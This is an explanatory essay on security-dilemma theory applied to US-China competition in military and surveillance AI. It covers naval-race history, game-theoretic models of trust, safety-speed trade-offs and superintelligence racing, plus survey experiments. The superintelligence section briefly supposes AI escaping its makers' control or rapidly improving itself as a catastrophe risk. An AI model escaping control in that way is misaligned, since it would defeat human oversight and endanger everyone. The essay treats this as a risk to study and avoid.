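# How AI advances in surveillance and weapons feed distrust and racing between states and companies

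## The feedback between new capabilities and distrust

Artificial intelligence (AI) can pick out targets in satellite images, steer drones, translate intercepted calls and search for flaws in other people's computer systems. A state may acquire such abilities only to protect itself, but its rivals cannot be sure of that, so they build something similar or try to cut off its supply of chips and expertise. The first state may then take their response as proof that they were hostile all along. Political scientists have studied this kind of feedback since the start of the Cold War, mostly in relation to armies, fleets and nuclear missiles. They disagree about how much of any given rivalry it explains, and the debate on AI now includes the same disagreement.

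The most important rivalry here is between the United States and China, the two leading producers of AI. The main American actors are the White House, Congress, the Pentagon, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which build frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Nvidia designs the chips that most of these companies use, and Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and police. In China, the Communist Party leadership sets policy and the People's Liberation Army is the military customer. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build models, Huawei makes chips and telephone networks, and Hikvision makes cameras. The companies also compete with one another, with some of the same distrust.

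### The security dilemma

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. The political scientist John Herz named the problem as the Cold War was setting in. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has reason to fear attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others, who then feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Herz called this a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation". It can happen even if nobody wants a war, and good intentions do not remove it. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, explains that a government that feels certain of its rival's goodwill today must still consider that the rival might turn aggressive later, and that it cannot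 credibly guarantee its own future conduct either.

Two models, both of which go back to a 1976 book by Robert Jervis, lead to opposite conclusions about what a government should do when a rival starts arming. In the spiral model, rivalry grows because each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression. In the version taught in MIT OpenCourseWare's *American Foreign Policy Lecture Slides* (2017), one side punishes the other in the hope of better behaviour, the other becomes frightened or offended and hardens its position, and the first concludes that its punishment was too mild. Two states with only minor differences can reach war this way, and the remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, the rival really is aggressive and restraint invites exploitation. Concessions are a mistake because the rival infers that threats work, makes more demands, and disbelieves the final warning.

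The choice between the models depends mainly on whether the other side is an aggressor and knows it. The MIT notes add that it also depends on whether a concession is cumulative, meaning that it lets the other side take what it could not take before. This condition matters a good deal for AI.

Some spirals involve no mistake. In the tragic case that Van Evera describes in *Three Types of Spirals*, a state knows that its measures threaten a neighbour and expects a hostile answer, but goes ahead because it sees no other way to be safe. Other spirals rest on error, such as believing that threats make people compliant or not knowing what the rival regards as vital. Better information can end a spiral that rests on error, but it does little when both governments already see their situation correctly.

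The rivalry between the British and German navies before the First World War is a standard example, and a good one because historians still argue about it. Germany's Navy Bills of 1898 and 1900 planned a fleet with two capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. According to Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, the fleet's architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted it to give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea and leverage to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world empire. When Britain launched the Dreadnought, a much stronger type of battleship, in 1906, Germany adopted the type, and in 1908 it increased its building rate to four large ships a year. Britain responded after the "Navy Scare" of 1909 with a massive building programme.

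By then Germans feared a sudden British strike, and the British suspected that Germany was building ships in secret. One alarm began in autumn 1908, when a British attaché reported an extra German battleship. In fact, a shipbuilder had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers in Danzig. When Britain entered the war in 1914, it had 45 of the new capital ships built or under construction, and Germany had 26. Bönker judges that the race did not cause the decision to go to war but left little room for diplomacy.

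### Five links, and what would confirm or refute them

The same process, applied to AI, has five links:

1. One side's new capability becomes known to a rival.
2. The rival judges how strong it is and what it is for.
3. The rival responds, for example with a programme of its own, a trade ban or more spying.
4. The first side reads the response as confirmation of hostile intent.
5. Restraint becomes harder to defend in the first side's own politics, and it builds more.

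If any one of these fails, the loop does not close.

A rival state can learn of a capability through a publication, a public test, a leak or a spy. Dates are the main evidence for whether that knowledge led the state to act. It did if officials discussed the capability before they acted, but not if they had already decided what to do before they heard of it.

The rival's judgment of the capability is much harder to observe, because officials form it in intelligence assessments and closed meetings. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three sources of trouble: mistrust (uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities), misperception (an imperfect view of what the adversary has done), and misunderstanding (uncertainty about what the adversary believes). The phantom battleship of 1908 was a misperception in this sense. Internal papers showing that officials really feared the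 new capability would support the link, while papers showing that they dismissed it, or welcomed it as a pretext for something they already wanted, would count against the link.

A rival's programme is a response to a new capability only if it would not have happened anyway. The best evidence would be a programme that the rival started after the news, scaled to match the reported capability, and justified by citing it in private as well as in public. Funding that began before the news, or that keeps growing after the threat recedes, suggests that the programme would have happened anyway.

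The MIT OpenCourseWare notes contain a psychological explanation of why a government would misread a reaction that it provoked. Officials think their own conduct is milder than it is. They blame any aggressiveness they do admit on circumstances, above all the other side's behaviour, and assume that the other side knows this, so they see its hostility as malice. Kaiser Wilhelm II told a senior British diplomat in August 1908 that Britain had no reason for concern about German shipbuilding, and apparently left the meeting believing that he had made his case. Records of officials raising their estimate of a rival's hostility because of its response would confirm this link. It would be refuted if officials had predicted the response and accepted it for the sake of safety, which would leave Van Evera's tragic case, where the build-up happens without the misreading.

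*Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025), a Chinese account of AI policy, describes much the same pattern and applies Herz's concept directly to China and the United States. In this account, China's industrial plan "Made in China 2025" and its spending on high technology made American policymakers fear that their country would lose its lead. Washington tightened its export controls, the rules that ban selling a technology abroad or require a license for it, and Beijing saw this as an effort to contain China and deny it legitimate progress. The paper is useful evidence of how the controls look from Beijing, but it cannot settle whether Washington read China's plans correctly.

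The effect on domestic politics has a precedent in the early Cold War. Jervis reports the argument that President Truman had to exaggerate the Soviet threat to convince the public that a wartime ally had become an adversary, and that leaders afterwards knew they would suffer for any attempt to reduce tensions. For AI, evidence of this effect would be legislators or officials dropping a restraint they had favoured and citing the rival's response as their reason. Leaders making concessions without being punished politically would be evidence against it, as would a hawkish campaign that began before the rival acted.

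A state's behaviour rarely shows whether it acts from hope of gain or fear of loss, because both can produce the same hostile acts. Jervis remarks that if behaviour revealed the motive, states would presumably recognise the security dilemma and try to cope with it. He directs historians to the archives, but warns that even complete records might not show how a rival would have responded to a friendlier policy. Most of the relevant records on AI are still closed. The remaining evidence is largely public acts and statements, which governments choose with an audience in mind, so conclusions about their private fears must stay tentative.

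### Three other explanations

A rivalry may instead come from real hostile aims. If one side simply wants what the other has, its rival's alarm is correct and there is no misreading to clear up. Tirpitz's plan to use the fleet as a lever fits this explanation better than it fits mutual fear. Jervis comes close to the same view of Stalin, whom he doubts any reasonable American effort could have reassured. He traces the Cold War's root to a clash of social systems, but thinks the nuclear competition did resemble a security dilemma after the mid-1960s, because fear of inferiority drove both governments more than hope of gain did. He also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides might settle for safety but technology or shifting power makes it unattainable. In principle, an attempt at reassurance can separate these cases, though one side has to take the risk of making it. A frightened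 state that can be reassured will reciprocate, while an aggressor will take the concession and give nothing back.

Parallel modernisation means that two states build similar forces for their own reasons, not in response to each other. Until well after 1906, Britain planned its navy mainly around feared confrontations with France and Russia, the defence of a global empire and tight budgets. Bönker notes that many historians of the Royal Navy now play down the race with Germany, while scholars of German policy still insist that the challenge was serious. A sceptic can make the same case about AI, since any large military would want cheap drones and software that sorts images, whoever its rival was. Whether "arms race" is the right label for what the United States and China are doing depends partly on whether each is building in response to the other.

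Some domestic interests also gain from talk of a race. Before 1914 these included shipbuilders, navy leagues, newspapers and Tirpitz, who could block any naval agreement with Britain that Germany's chancellors pursued. In AI, a company that wants lighter rules or public money has a similar motive to talk of a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". This statement is evidence that such talk exists, but not that it changed a government's decision.

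These explanations can all be true at once, and so can the feedback loop. Jervis allows that the Cold War may have had several causes, any one of which would have been enough. Lobbies can also be part of the loop, when a rival's response gives them a new argument. For most of the AI cases, the sensible question is how much of a particular step the loop explains.

### Why intentions are hard to read in AI

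In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. AI makes such distinctions unusually difficult, starting with the one between military and civilian uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses "distinguishability" to mean how easily an observer can separate a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian drones. AI is harder still to classify because it is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, with uses across the whole economy. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for engineers to repair can also find flaws in the software of a foreign power grid. Purchases reveal little about the intended use, since both tasks need the same chips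 and data centres.

AI is also difficult to inspect. Rendall and colleagues write that it "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy, hide or retrain. An inspector with enough access to establish what the model can do would also have enough access to steal it, so even an owner with nothing to hide has a defensible reason to refuse.

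The strength of an AI system is uncertain even to its makers, who often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it. Rendall and colleagues judge current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often inaccurate. They conclude that two sides could go to war each believing that it had a good chance of winning, and that one of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) had earlier distinguished uncertainty about how powerful AI will become from uncertainty about how armies will use it. He compares the latter to the 1930s, when every major power knew the general capabilities of aircraft and mechanised artillery, but none knew for sure how they would be used in battle until Germany overran Poland and France.

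Meserole also points out that markets can reduce uncertainty. Companies develop most AI for sale, so each side can learn from the market about what the other can do. Strict trade controls would remove some of that information, and so could deepen the uncertainty that led a government to impose them.

The stakes of AI competition rise when states fear falling behind for good. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an early lead in AI might speed up the development of still better AI, until laggards could no longer catch up. States would then want assurances about each other's development work. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that national security officials could grow more worried about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, even if it remains deeply uncertain whether one is technically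 possible. That fear supports the spiral model, since officials can act on it even though nobody can test it. It also supports the deterrence model, because if leads compound, chips and models are cumulative in the sense of the MIT notes, and a concession to a hostile rival would be very hard to take back.

### Why surveillance belongs beside weapons

Surveillance can undo a defence that depends on secrecy, and nuclear deterrence is the clearest case. Submarines and mobile missile launchers can survive a surprise attack and retaliate because the attacker cannot find them. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts worry AI could locate and destroy both. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart such methods. They reply that even an unjustified fear of a first strike might make states quick to fire in a crisis.

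Surveillance also reaches a rival's people. A foreign intelligence service can use phone locations, faces, messages and payment records to decide which officials to recruit or blackmail and which exiles to follow. Jervis points out that "security" may refer to individuals, a regime, a state or the values any of them hold. A missile mostly threatens a state and its residents, while foreign access to a population's data can alarm a government that fears losing power or one that considers privacy part of what it is defending.

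The secrecy of spying also changes how the loop starts. Navies display their ships, but an intelligence service gains most from an ability nobody knows about. A rival therefore tends to learn of it through a leak or an accusation, and cannot easily verify a later promise to stop. But surveillance can also ease a rivalry. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, which would let each side check what the other has built.

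## When fear alone is enough to start a race: the formal models

Real rivalries are poor tests of whether fear alone can start a race, because real rivals also have ambitions, budgets and arms industries. A formal model can leave those out. The modeller specifies what each side may do and how much it values each outcome, then works out what a rational government would choose. In several of these models, two governments arm against each other although neither wants anything the other has. The newer models also include the possibility that the technology itself may cause a disaster for both sides, a danger that battleships did not pose.

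### Attack, defence and Jervis's four worlds

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If every hunter stays at his post, they trap the stag and all eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would rather share the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit himself.

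Jervis thinks states act on such doubts mainly because of what they would lose if they held back and their rival did not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. In the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could tolerate a temporary Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead would make catastrophe "all but certain", so the two camps could have disagreed about the bomb even if they had agreed about Soviet intentions.

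How much one state's safety costs another depends on two conditions. One is whether attack has the advantage, in the sense that destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than holding one's own. If defence is cheaper than attack, each reaction in a build-up is smaller than the one before, and the race dies down. If striking first pays, a crisis can become a war that neither side planned. The other condition is whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis combines the two into four worlds:

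| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can probably all be safe at once |
| **Forces look different** | Aggression is possible, but an aggressor's purchases give warning | "Doubly stable": peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive arms |

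Jervis had tanks and missiles in mind, but different uses of AI belong in different worlds. Software that finds flaws in other software serves both attack and defence. If attackers can use a flaw before defenders can fix it, the software belongs in the doubly dangerous world, and a government has reason to break into its rival's networks before the rival breaks into its own. If defenders usually fix flaws first, the same software is much less threatening.

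A sensor network that uses AI to follow missile submarines is easier to recognise, and a state could reassure its rival by not building one. Jervis pointed out in the 1970s, however, that a navy may want to study submarine-hunting just to learn what an enemy could do to its own boats. An AI system that shoots down small drones over its owner's cities comes closest to the doubly stable world. But Jervis counts a similar shield against nuclear missiles as offensive, because a state that no longer feared retaliation could threaten others freely.

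Nobody knows which world AI will fit best overall. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect it to favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. Even a mistaken belief that attack has the advantage could be enough to start a race. Before 1914, most European leaders thought attack had a large advantage, so they armed heavily and planned to move first. When war came, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis thinks Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood the technology they already had.

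### How much trust is enough

The political scientist Andrew Kydd turned the fear of exploitation into a game in which neither side knows what the other wants. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, and a hostile state prefers to exploit. Cooperating here means holding back, and defecting means arming or taking advantage of the other side's restraint. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, use these payoffs:

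| What happens | Benign state gets | Hostile state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It alone defects | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It alone cooperates | −1 | −1 |

A hostile state does better by defecting whatever its rival does. A benign state's choice depends on trust, the probability *t* it assigns to its rival being willing to cooperate if the rival expects cooperation in return. If the benign state cooperates, it gets 2 with probability *t* and −1 otherwise, which averages 3*t* − 1. If it defects, it gets 1 with probability *t* and 0 otherwise, which averages *t*. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3*t* − 1 ≥ *t*, so the state needs trust of at least 1/2 to cooperate.

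Now suppose that the rival develops an AI system that could blind the state's air defences, raising the state's loss from being exploited from 1 to 3. The average payoff from cooperating is then 5*t* − 3, and the threshold rises to 3/4. In general, if the loss from exploitation is *L*, the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*), so a loss of 9 would require 90% trust. A government that trusts its rival at 60% would have cooperated before the breakthrough but arms after it, even though neither side's intentions have changed and the government trusts its rival as much as before.

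How the state with the breakthrough interprets this depends on how well it understands the other side's fear. If it sees how exposed the other side is, it expects the other side to arm whether benign or hostile, and it arms too. It learns nothing about the other side's intentions, because a benign state and a hostile one would both have armed.

But suppose the side with the new system regards it as harmless. That side then still expects a benign rival with 60% trust to cooperate, so when the rival arms, it concludes that the rival must be hostile and its trust falls to zero. In this game, fear alone is enough to start a race, but distrust grows only if at least one side misjudges how threatening it looks, which is the central mistake in the spiral model. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) covers models of repeated encounters in which public misperceptions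 eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps.

### Buying trust with a costly signal

Two benign states can escape a race if they play the game twice, with different stakes each time. Cooperation in the first round can work as a costly signal, an act of restraint that a hostile state would lose too much by faking. Examples in Yoder and Haynes include cutting military investment and buying mainly defensive weapons. Kydd (2000) argues in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such signals can work between trustworthy states if they will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states.

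Suppose the payoffs are those above and trust is only 1/4, far too low for cooperation in a single round. Let *a* be the stakes of the first round relative to the second. A hostile state expects to gain 0.5*a* by defecting in the first round. If it poses as benign instead, it expects to lose 0.5*a* in that round and then gain 0.5 by cheating the rival it has fooled. It therefore defects in the first round if *a* is above 0.5. A benign state that cooperates expects to lose 0.25*a* and then gain 0.5, while defecting would bring it 0.25*a*, so it cooperates if *a* is below 1. When *a* is between 0.5 and 1, only benign states cooperate in the first round. Each state then knows whether the other is benign, and two benign states can cooperate fully in the second round.

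If being exploited means a loss of 3, that range shrinks to between 0.2 and 0.25. A breakthrough thus raises the trust needed for cooperation and makes it harder to find a signal of the right size. The range never closes completely, and Kydd concludes that benign states can always reassure each other in the end, however mistrustful they are at first. But the range is hard to find in practice, because a real government does not know its rival's payoffs. AI may also be hard to divide into small stakes. A state can scrap ten of a thousand missiles, but it has no equally small step to offer with a single advanced model.

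Offensive realists, a school of international relations theorists that includes John Mearsheimer, reject this solution. They argue that states can almost never be confident about each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. In their view, a frightened state won't take the risks needed to make its restraint convincing, and a hostile state could easily fake any restraint that a frightened state would consider safe. Yoder and Haynes answer that this does not follow for rational states, because Kydd's game always contains stakes that are neither too risky for a frightened state nor too easy for a hostile one to fake, and a rational state cannot ignore the information in a signal. They allow that offensive realism may still describe how people behave, since participants in their laboratory test cooperated much less than the game predicts.

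Offensive realists have a better argument that governments change, whereas Kydd's game fixes each side's type for both rounds. This matters more if a lead in AI lasts, because a later, less friendly government would inherit it. The game also doesn't imply that distrust is usually mistaken. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd (2007) argues that most Cold War mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

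### When speed costs safety

In Kydd's game, a state decides only whether to arm. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also let it choose how carefully to build the technology. Each of two states has a research capability *x* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows the work, so the state's performance in the race is *k* = *x* − *s*. The winner deploys the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both sides. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the level of enmity if its rival wins safely. At full enmity, a safe victory for the rival is thus as bad as a disaster. The probability that state *i* beats state *j* is

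e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

where *m* is decisiveness, or how far a small lead raises the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 55% chance at *m* = 2 and 88% at *m* = 20.

A state can gain that lead by reducing safety. Suppose two equally capable states both choose full safety, with enmity at 0.9. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.55. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, it gains a lead of 0.1 but accepts a 10% risk that its own victory ends in disaster. At *m* = 2, its expected payoff falls to 0.54, so the cut is not worth making. At *m* = 20, it rises to 0.80. Its rival has the same incentive, so both end up less safe than they would have liked.

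Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows what will work, and high once a technology mainly improves on an existing one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. As the estimates narrowed, American scientists became more secretive and pressed on with less attention to safety. The timing fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

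An AI race would be highly decisive in this sense if more computing power reliably produced a better model, and less so if progress depended on an idea nobody has had yet. States act on what they believe about this, so overconfidence that AI will advance quickly could itself lead them to take more risks.

### What a state learns about its rival

In this model, accurate information about a rival can calm a race or intensify it, depending on how close the two states are. If they learn that they are far apart, the one behind gains little by cutting safety, and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety heavily, because a little less of it could decide the race.

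The effect is strongest when the better performer always wins. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that knows its capability lead is at least 0.9 chooses full safety. If its lead is 0.45, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If its lead is 0.09, it chooses 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster if it wins. At lower decisiveness, reducing safety does less to help a side win, and the calming effect is stronger. In the main numerical example, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Higher enmity never makes the race safer.

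The space race shows how a public test can speed up a rival's programme. The US government knew that the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had given the American programme low priority. He raised its priority after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

Secrecy did not calm the contest over long-range missiles in the same years. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about the Soviet force might have prevented this build-up. But the American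 arsenal kept growing after 1961 and passed 1,000 missiles by 1965. Fear of being behind cannot explain that growth, and the programme seems to have had support for other reasons.

### Laggards who cut corners

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time, and each can see how much the other knows. In every period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Waiting makes the technology safer but gives the rival time to win.

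A state gives up when it is so far behind that even gambling would give it little chance of winning. The danger comes from a laggard that could win with what it has now and would hate to lose. In one example, a laggard runs an 11% risk of disaster each time it deploys its best version. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance at a 1% risk. If enmity is high, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful after it catches up. The leader may also deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

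The two models give states different options, which is why this result seems to contradict the finding that close rivals are the most reckless. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its level of safety once and cannot wait to learn more. Stafford and colleagues let states wait, so a state that has caught up can gain by doing so. Neither model shows whether a government or company that caught up in AI would use its new position to test more carefully or to deploy sooner.

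The difference matters for any policy meant to hold a rival back, including limits on its supply of chips. The model predicts less risk if the policy leaves the rival hopelessly behind, but more if the rival is still capable and more hostile than before. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as a reason to widen or narrow gaps, and think reducing enmity may work better.

Safety research can also backfire in the model. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses its most powerful version if each attempt carries a disaster risk above about 20%. If engineers bring that risk below about 17%, both states use it at every stage, and the total chance of disaster rises sharply. Further improvements then make the race safer.

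### Superintelligence: attack first, or stop

The stakes are highest in a race to superintelligence, AI that would greatly exceed people in nearly all economically useful thinking. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call such a race self-defeating. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that racing maximises the dangers of great-power war and of losing control of the AI, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. War is a danger because a government that races in the belief that the winner could dominate the world must expect its rival to believe the same, and a rival that expects to be dominated has reason to attack before the race is over.

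Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government would be most likely to take such a risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A government therefore has little reason to attack unless it believes that superintelligence is achievable and close, though without that belief it also has little reason to race.

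Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too, as in the stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. Roussel and colleagues try to work out when each description applies. In their model, a state either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that its victory ends in catastrophe. Pausing is safe but gives a racing rival the advantage. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 in the harshest version, where the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe, both sides lose *C*, which can be far more than 1 because it might include human extinction.

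For two equally capable states in one version of the model, the formulas give these results:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.
- If *C* is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

Trust matters in the middle range, and the amount required falls quickly as the expected catastrophe gets worse. At *C* = 2, a state needs to think its rival is about 79% likely to pause, while at *C* = 5, 20% is enough. A breakthrough therefore raises the trust needed for cooperation if it mainly increases the fear of being exploited, as in Kydd's game, but lowers it if it mainly convinces both governments that the technology could escape their control.

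Unequal states are less stable. A state with a large lead may pause because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races unless *C* is about 4 or more. In the model, both sides also agree on the value of *C*. In practice, Washington or Beijing might fear losing control of AI much more than the other does, and would then have to decide whether to pause alone.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. Most of their evidence about governments is from 2023 and 2024, when President Biden signed an order on AI safety, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain, and several countries set up safety institutes. These steps show concern, but none required a state to stop building more capable AI. Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, and they leave open how either side would check that the other had paused.

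### Where the payoffs come from

No one has measured any of these payoffs. The rise in Kydd's threshold from 1/2 to 3/4 depends on a loss of 3 and on mutual cooperation being worth 1 more than exploiting the other side. If cooperation were worth 2 more, the same loss would give a threshold of 3/5, and a government with 60% trust would still cooperate after the breakthrough. People who accept the same mathematics can therefore recommend opposite policies if they disagree about how large the benefits of sharing AI would be.

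Observers also cannot use the models to tell whether a real state is benign or hostile, because both kinds arm when trust is below the threshold. The models mostly leave out domestic interests because they treat each country as a single decision-maker, yet a party that needs to win the next election may prefer a race that is bad for the country as a whole.

The list of options can bias a result as much as the payoffs do. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. It describes what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but leaves out the case in which neither did. It concludes that Britain should build.

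## Experiments and war games: how people and AI models respond to a rival's strength

In Kydd's game, two benign states can always reassure each other if they begin with stakes of the right size. Nobody can test this on real governments, but researchers can pay people to play the game and count how often they reassure each other. Researchers can also ask people in China and the United States how they would respond to a rival's build-up. More recently, researchers have had AI models play national leaders in simulated crises.

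### The trust game with real players

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. In each game, the experimenters paired two players at random and made each one benign or hostile by assigning different payoffs. In the final round, a benign player earned $1 if both cooperated and $0.67 for defecting against a partner who cooperated. For a hostile player, these amounts were reversed. Each player got $0.33 if both defected, and a player who cooperated while the other defected got nothing.

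Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. First-round stakes ranged from one-fifth of second-round stakes to twice as much. After the first round, each player guessed the partner's type and earned $0.50 if correct. Eighteen sessions produced 8,046 observations.

Costly signals worked as Kydd described. When the first-round stakes were lowest, hostile players often cooperated to hide their hostility, and benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves. When the stakes were highest, benign players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but they were much less willing to risk cooperating. Benign pairs therefore did best at intermediate stakes.

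Even then, the share of benign pairs that cooperated in the second round peaked at just over 40% across all levels of trust. When the chance of a benign partner was only one-third, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes. When the chance was two-thirds, cooperation peaked at 54%, while the model predicts 100%. Contrary to Kydd's conclusion, initial distrust made reassurance much harder.

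This caution cost the players money. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, a benign player could expect $0.91 from cooperating at the start and $0.65 from defecting. Across all the conditions in which cooperating had the higher expected payoff, benign players still defected 43% of the time. Those who defected guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people assume the worst, as offensive realists expect, and others don't. Players stated their beliefs after choosing, so the defectors may also have been justifying their choice, though being paid for correct guesses gave them a reason to be honest. Confusion about the rules is a less likely explanation, because people played much the same way at the end of a session as at the beginning.

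The game covers only part of the feedback loop. Subjects got a new random partner for every game, so neither trust nor resentment could build up. They also knew exactly what a hostile partner stood to gain, which no government knows about its rival. The failures in the laboratory were failures to begin cooperating, and a real spiral of distrust would add to them.

### Seeing through the rival's eyes

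In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested whether imagining the other side's point of view could ease rivalry when each side misses how threatening it looks. Their survey experiment on the Chinese and American publics found thinking consistent with the security dilemma, especially among the Chinese respondents. Taking the other side's perspective changed which policies people preferred, but it often led them to favour escalation over cooperation.

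*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a study for the US Army War College, concludes from research on the United States and China that taking an adversary's perspective can worsen security-dilemma thinking when people already feel highly threatened. One possible explanation is that people's existing beliefs shape what they imagine. Someone who imagines the rival as frightened has a reason to offer reassurance, while someone who imagines it as scheming has a reason to arm. Abbe also reports that Chinese observers see the United States more negatively than Americans see China, although American views may be becoming more negative too. Americans have a different weakness, a tendency to project their own point of view onto others. Abbe recommends seeking out information about the rival and testing assumptions against it, because imagination alone can strengthen a bias.

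Other experiments have had more encouraging results. In *Patriotism or Pressure?*, a preprint on the South China Sea dispute, perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, mostly without changing how people perceived the security dilemma. Nationalism consistently predicted hawkish views. The *Journal of Politics* blog post *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes an experiment that asked some of its 4,788 American respondents to take the perspective of China's or India's leader before judging a proposed treaty on climate change or nuclear weapons. Many hardly changed their minds, but support for the treaty rose considerably among independents and moderate Republicans. A treaty offers both sides something, whereas a military build-up mainly poses a threat, which may be why empathy helped in one setting and backfired in the other.

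Scholars' arguments against the security dilemma also seem to have little effect on the public. *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* describes a survey experiment that prompted people to consider four things that should make a rival less frightening: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, trade between the two countries, nuclear deterrence, and the fact that the other side faces the same dilemma. None of them easily reduced the threat that Americans and Chinese saw in each other. If these results hold for AI, a plainly defensive system, such as one that shoots down drones over its owner's cities, might reassure a foreign public less than Jervis's argument implies. But a short survey prompt has to offset years of news coverage, so its failure does not prove that a lasting policy of restraint would also fail.

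### Why a lead may not feel safe

Some experimental evidence suggests that power makes people see a rival as more threatening, so a government that gains a lead in AI might not relax. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. All read that there was a 10% chance of the neighbour eventually attacking them with it. Some also read that their own country was much more powerful and had a 90% chance of destroying the neighbour's programme. The rest read that the two countries were about equal and that an attack on the programme had a 10% chance of success. The people with the powerful country saw the neighbour as more threatening, even though the stated danger was the same.

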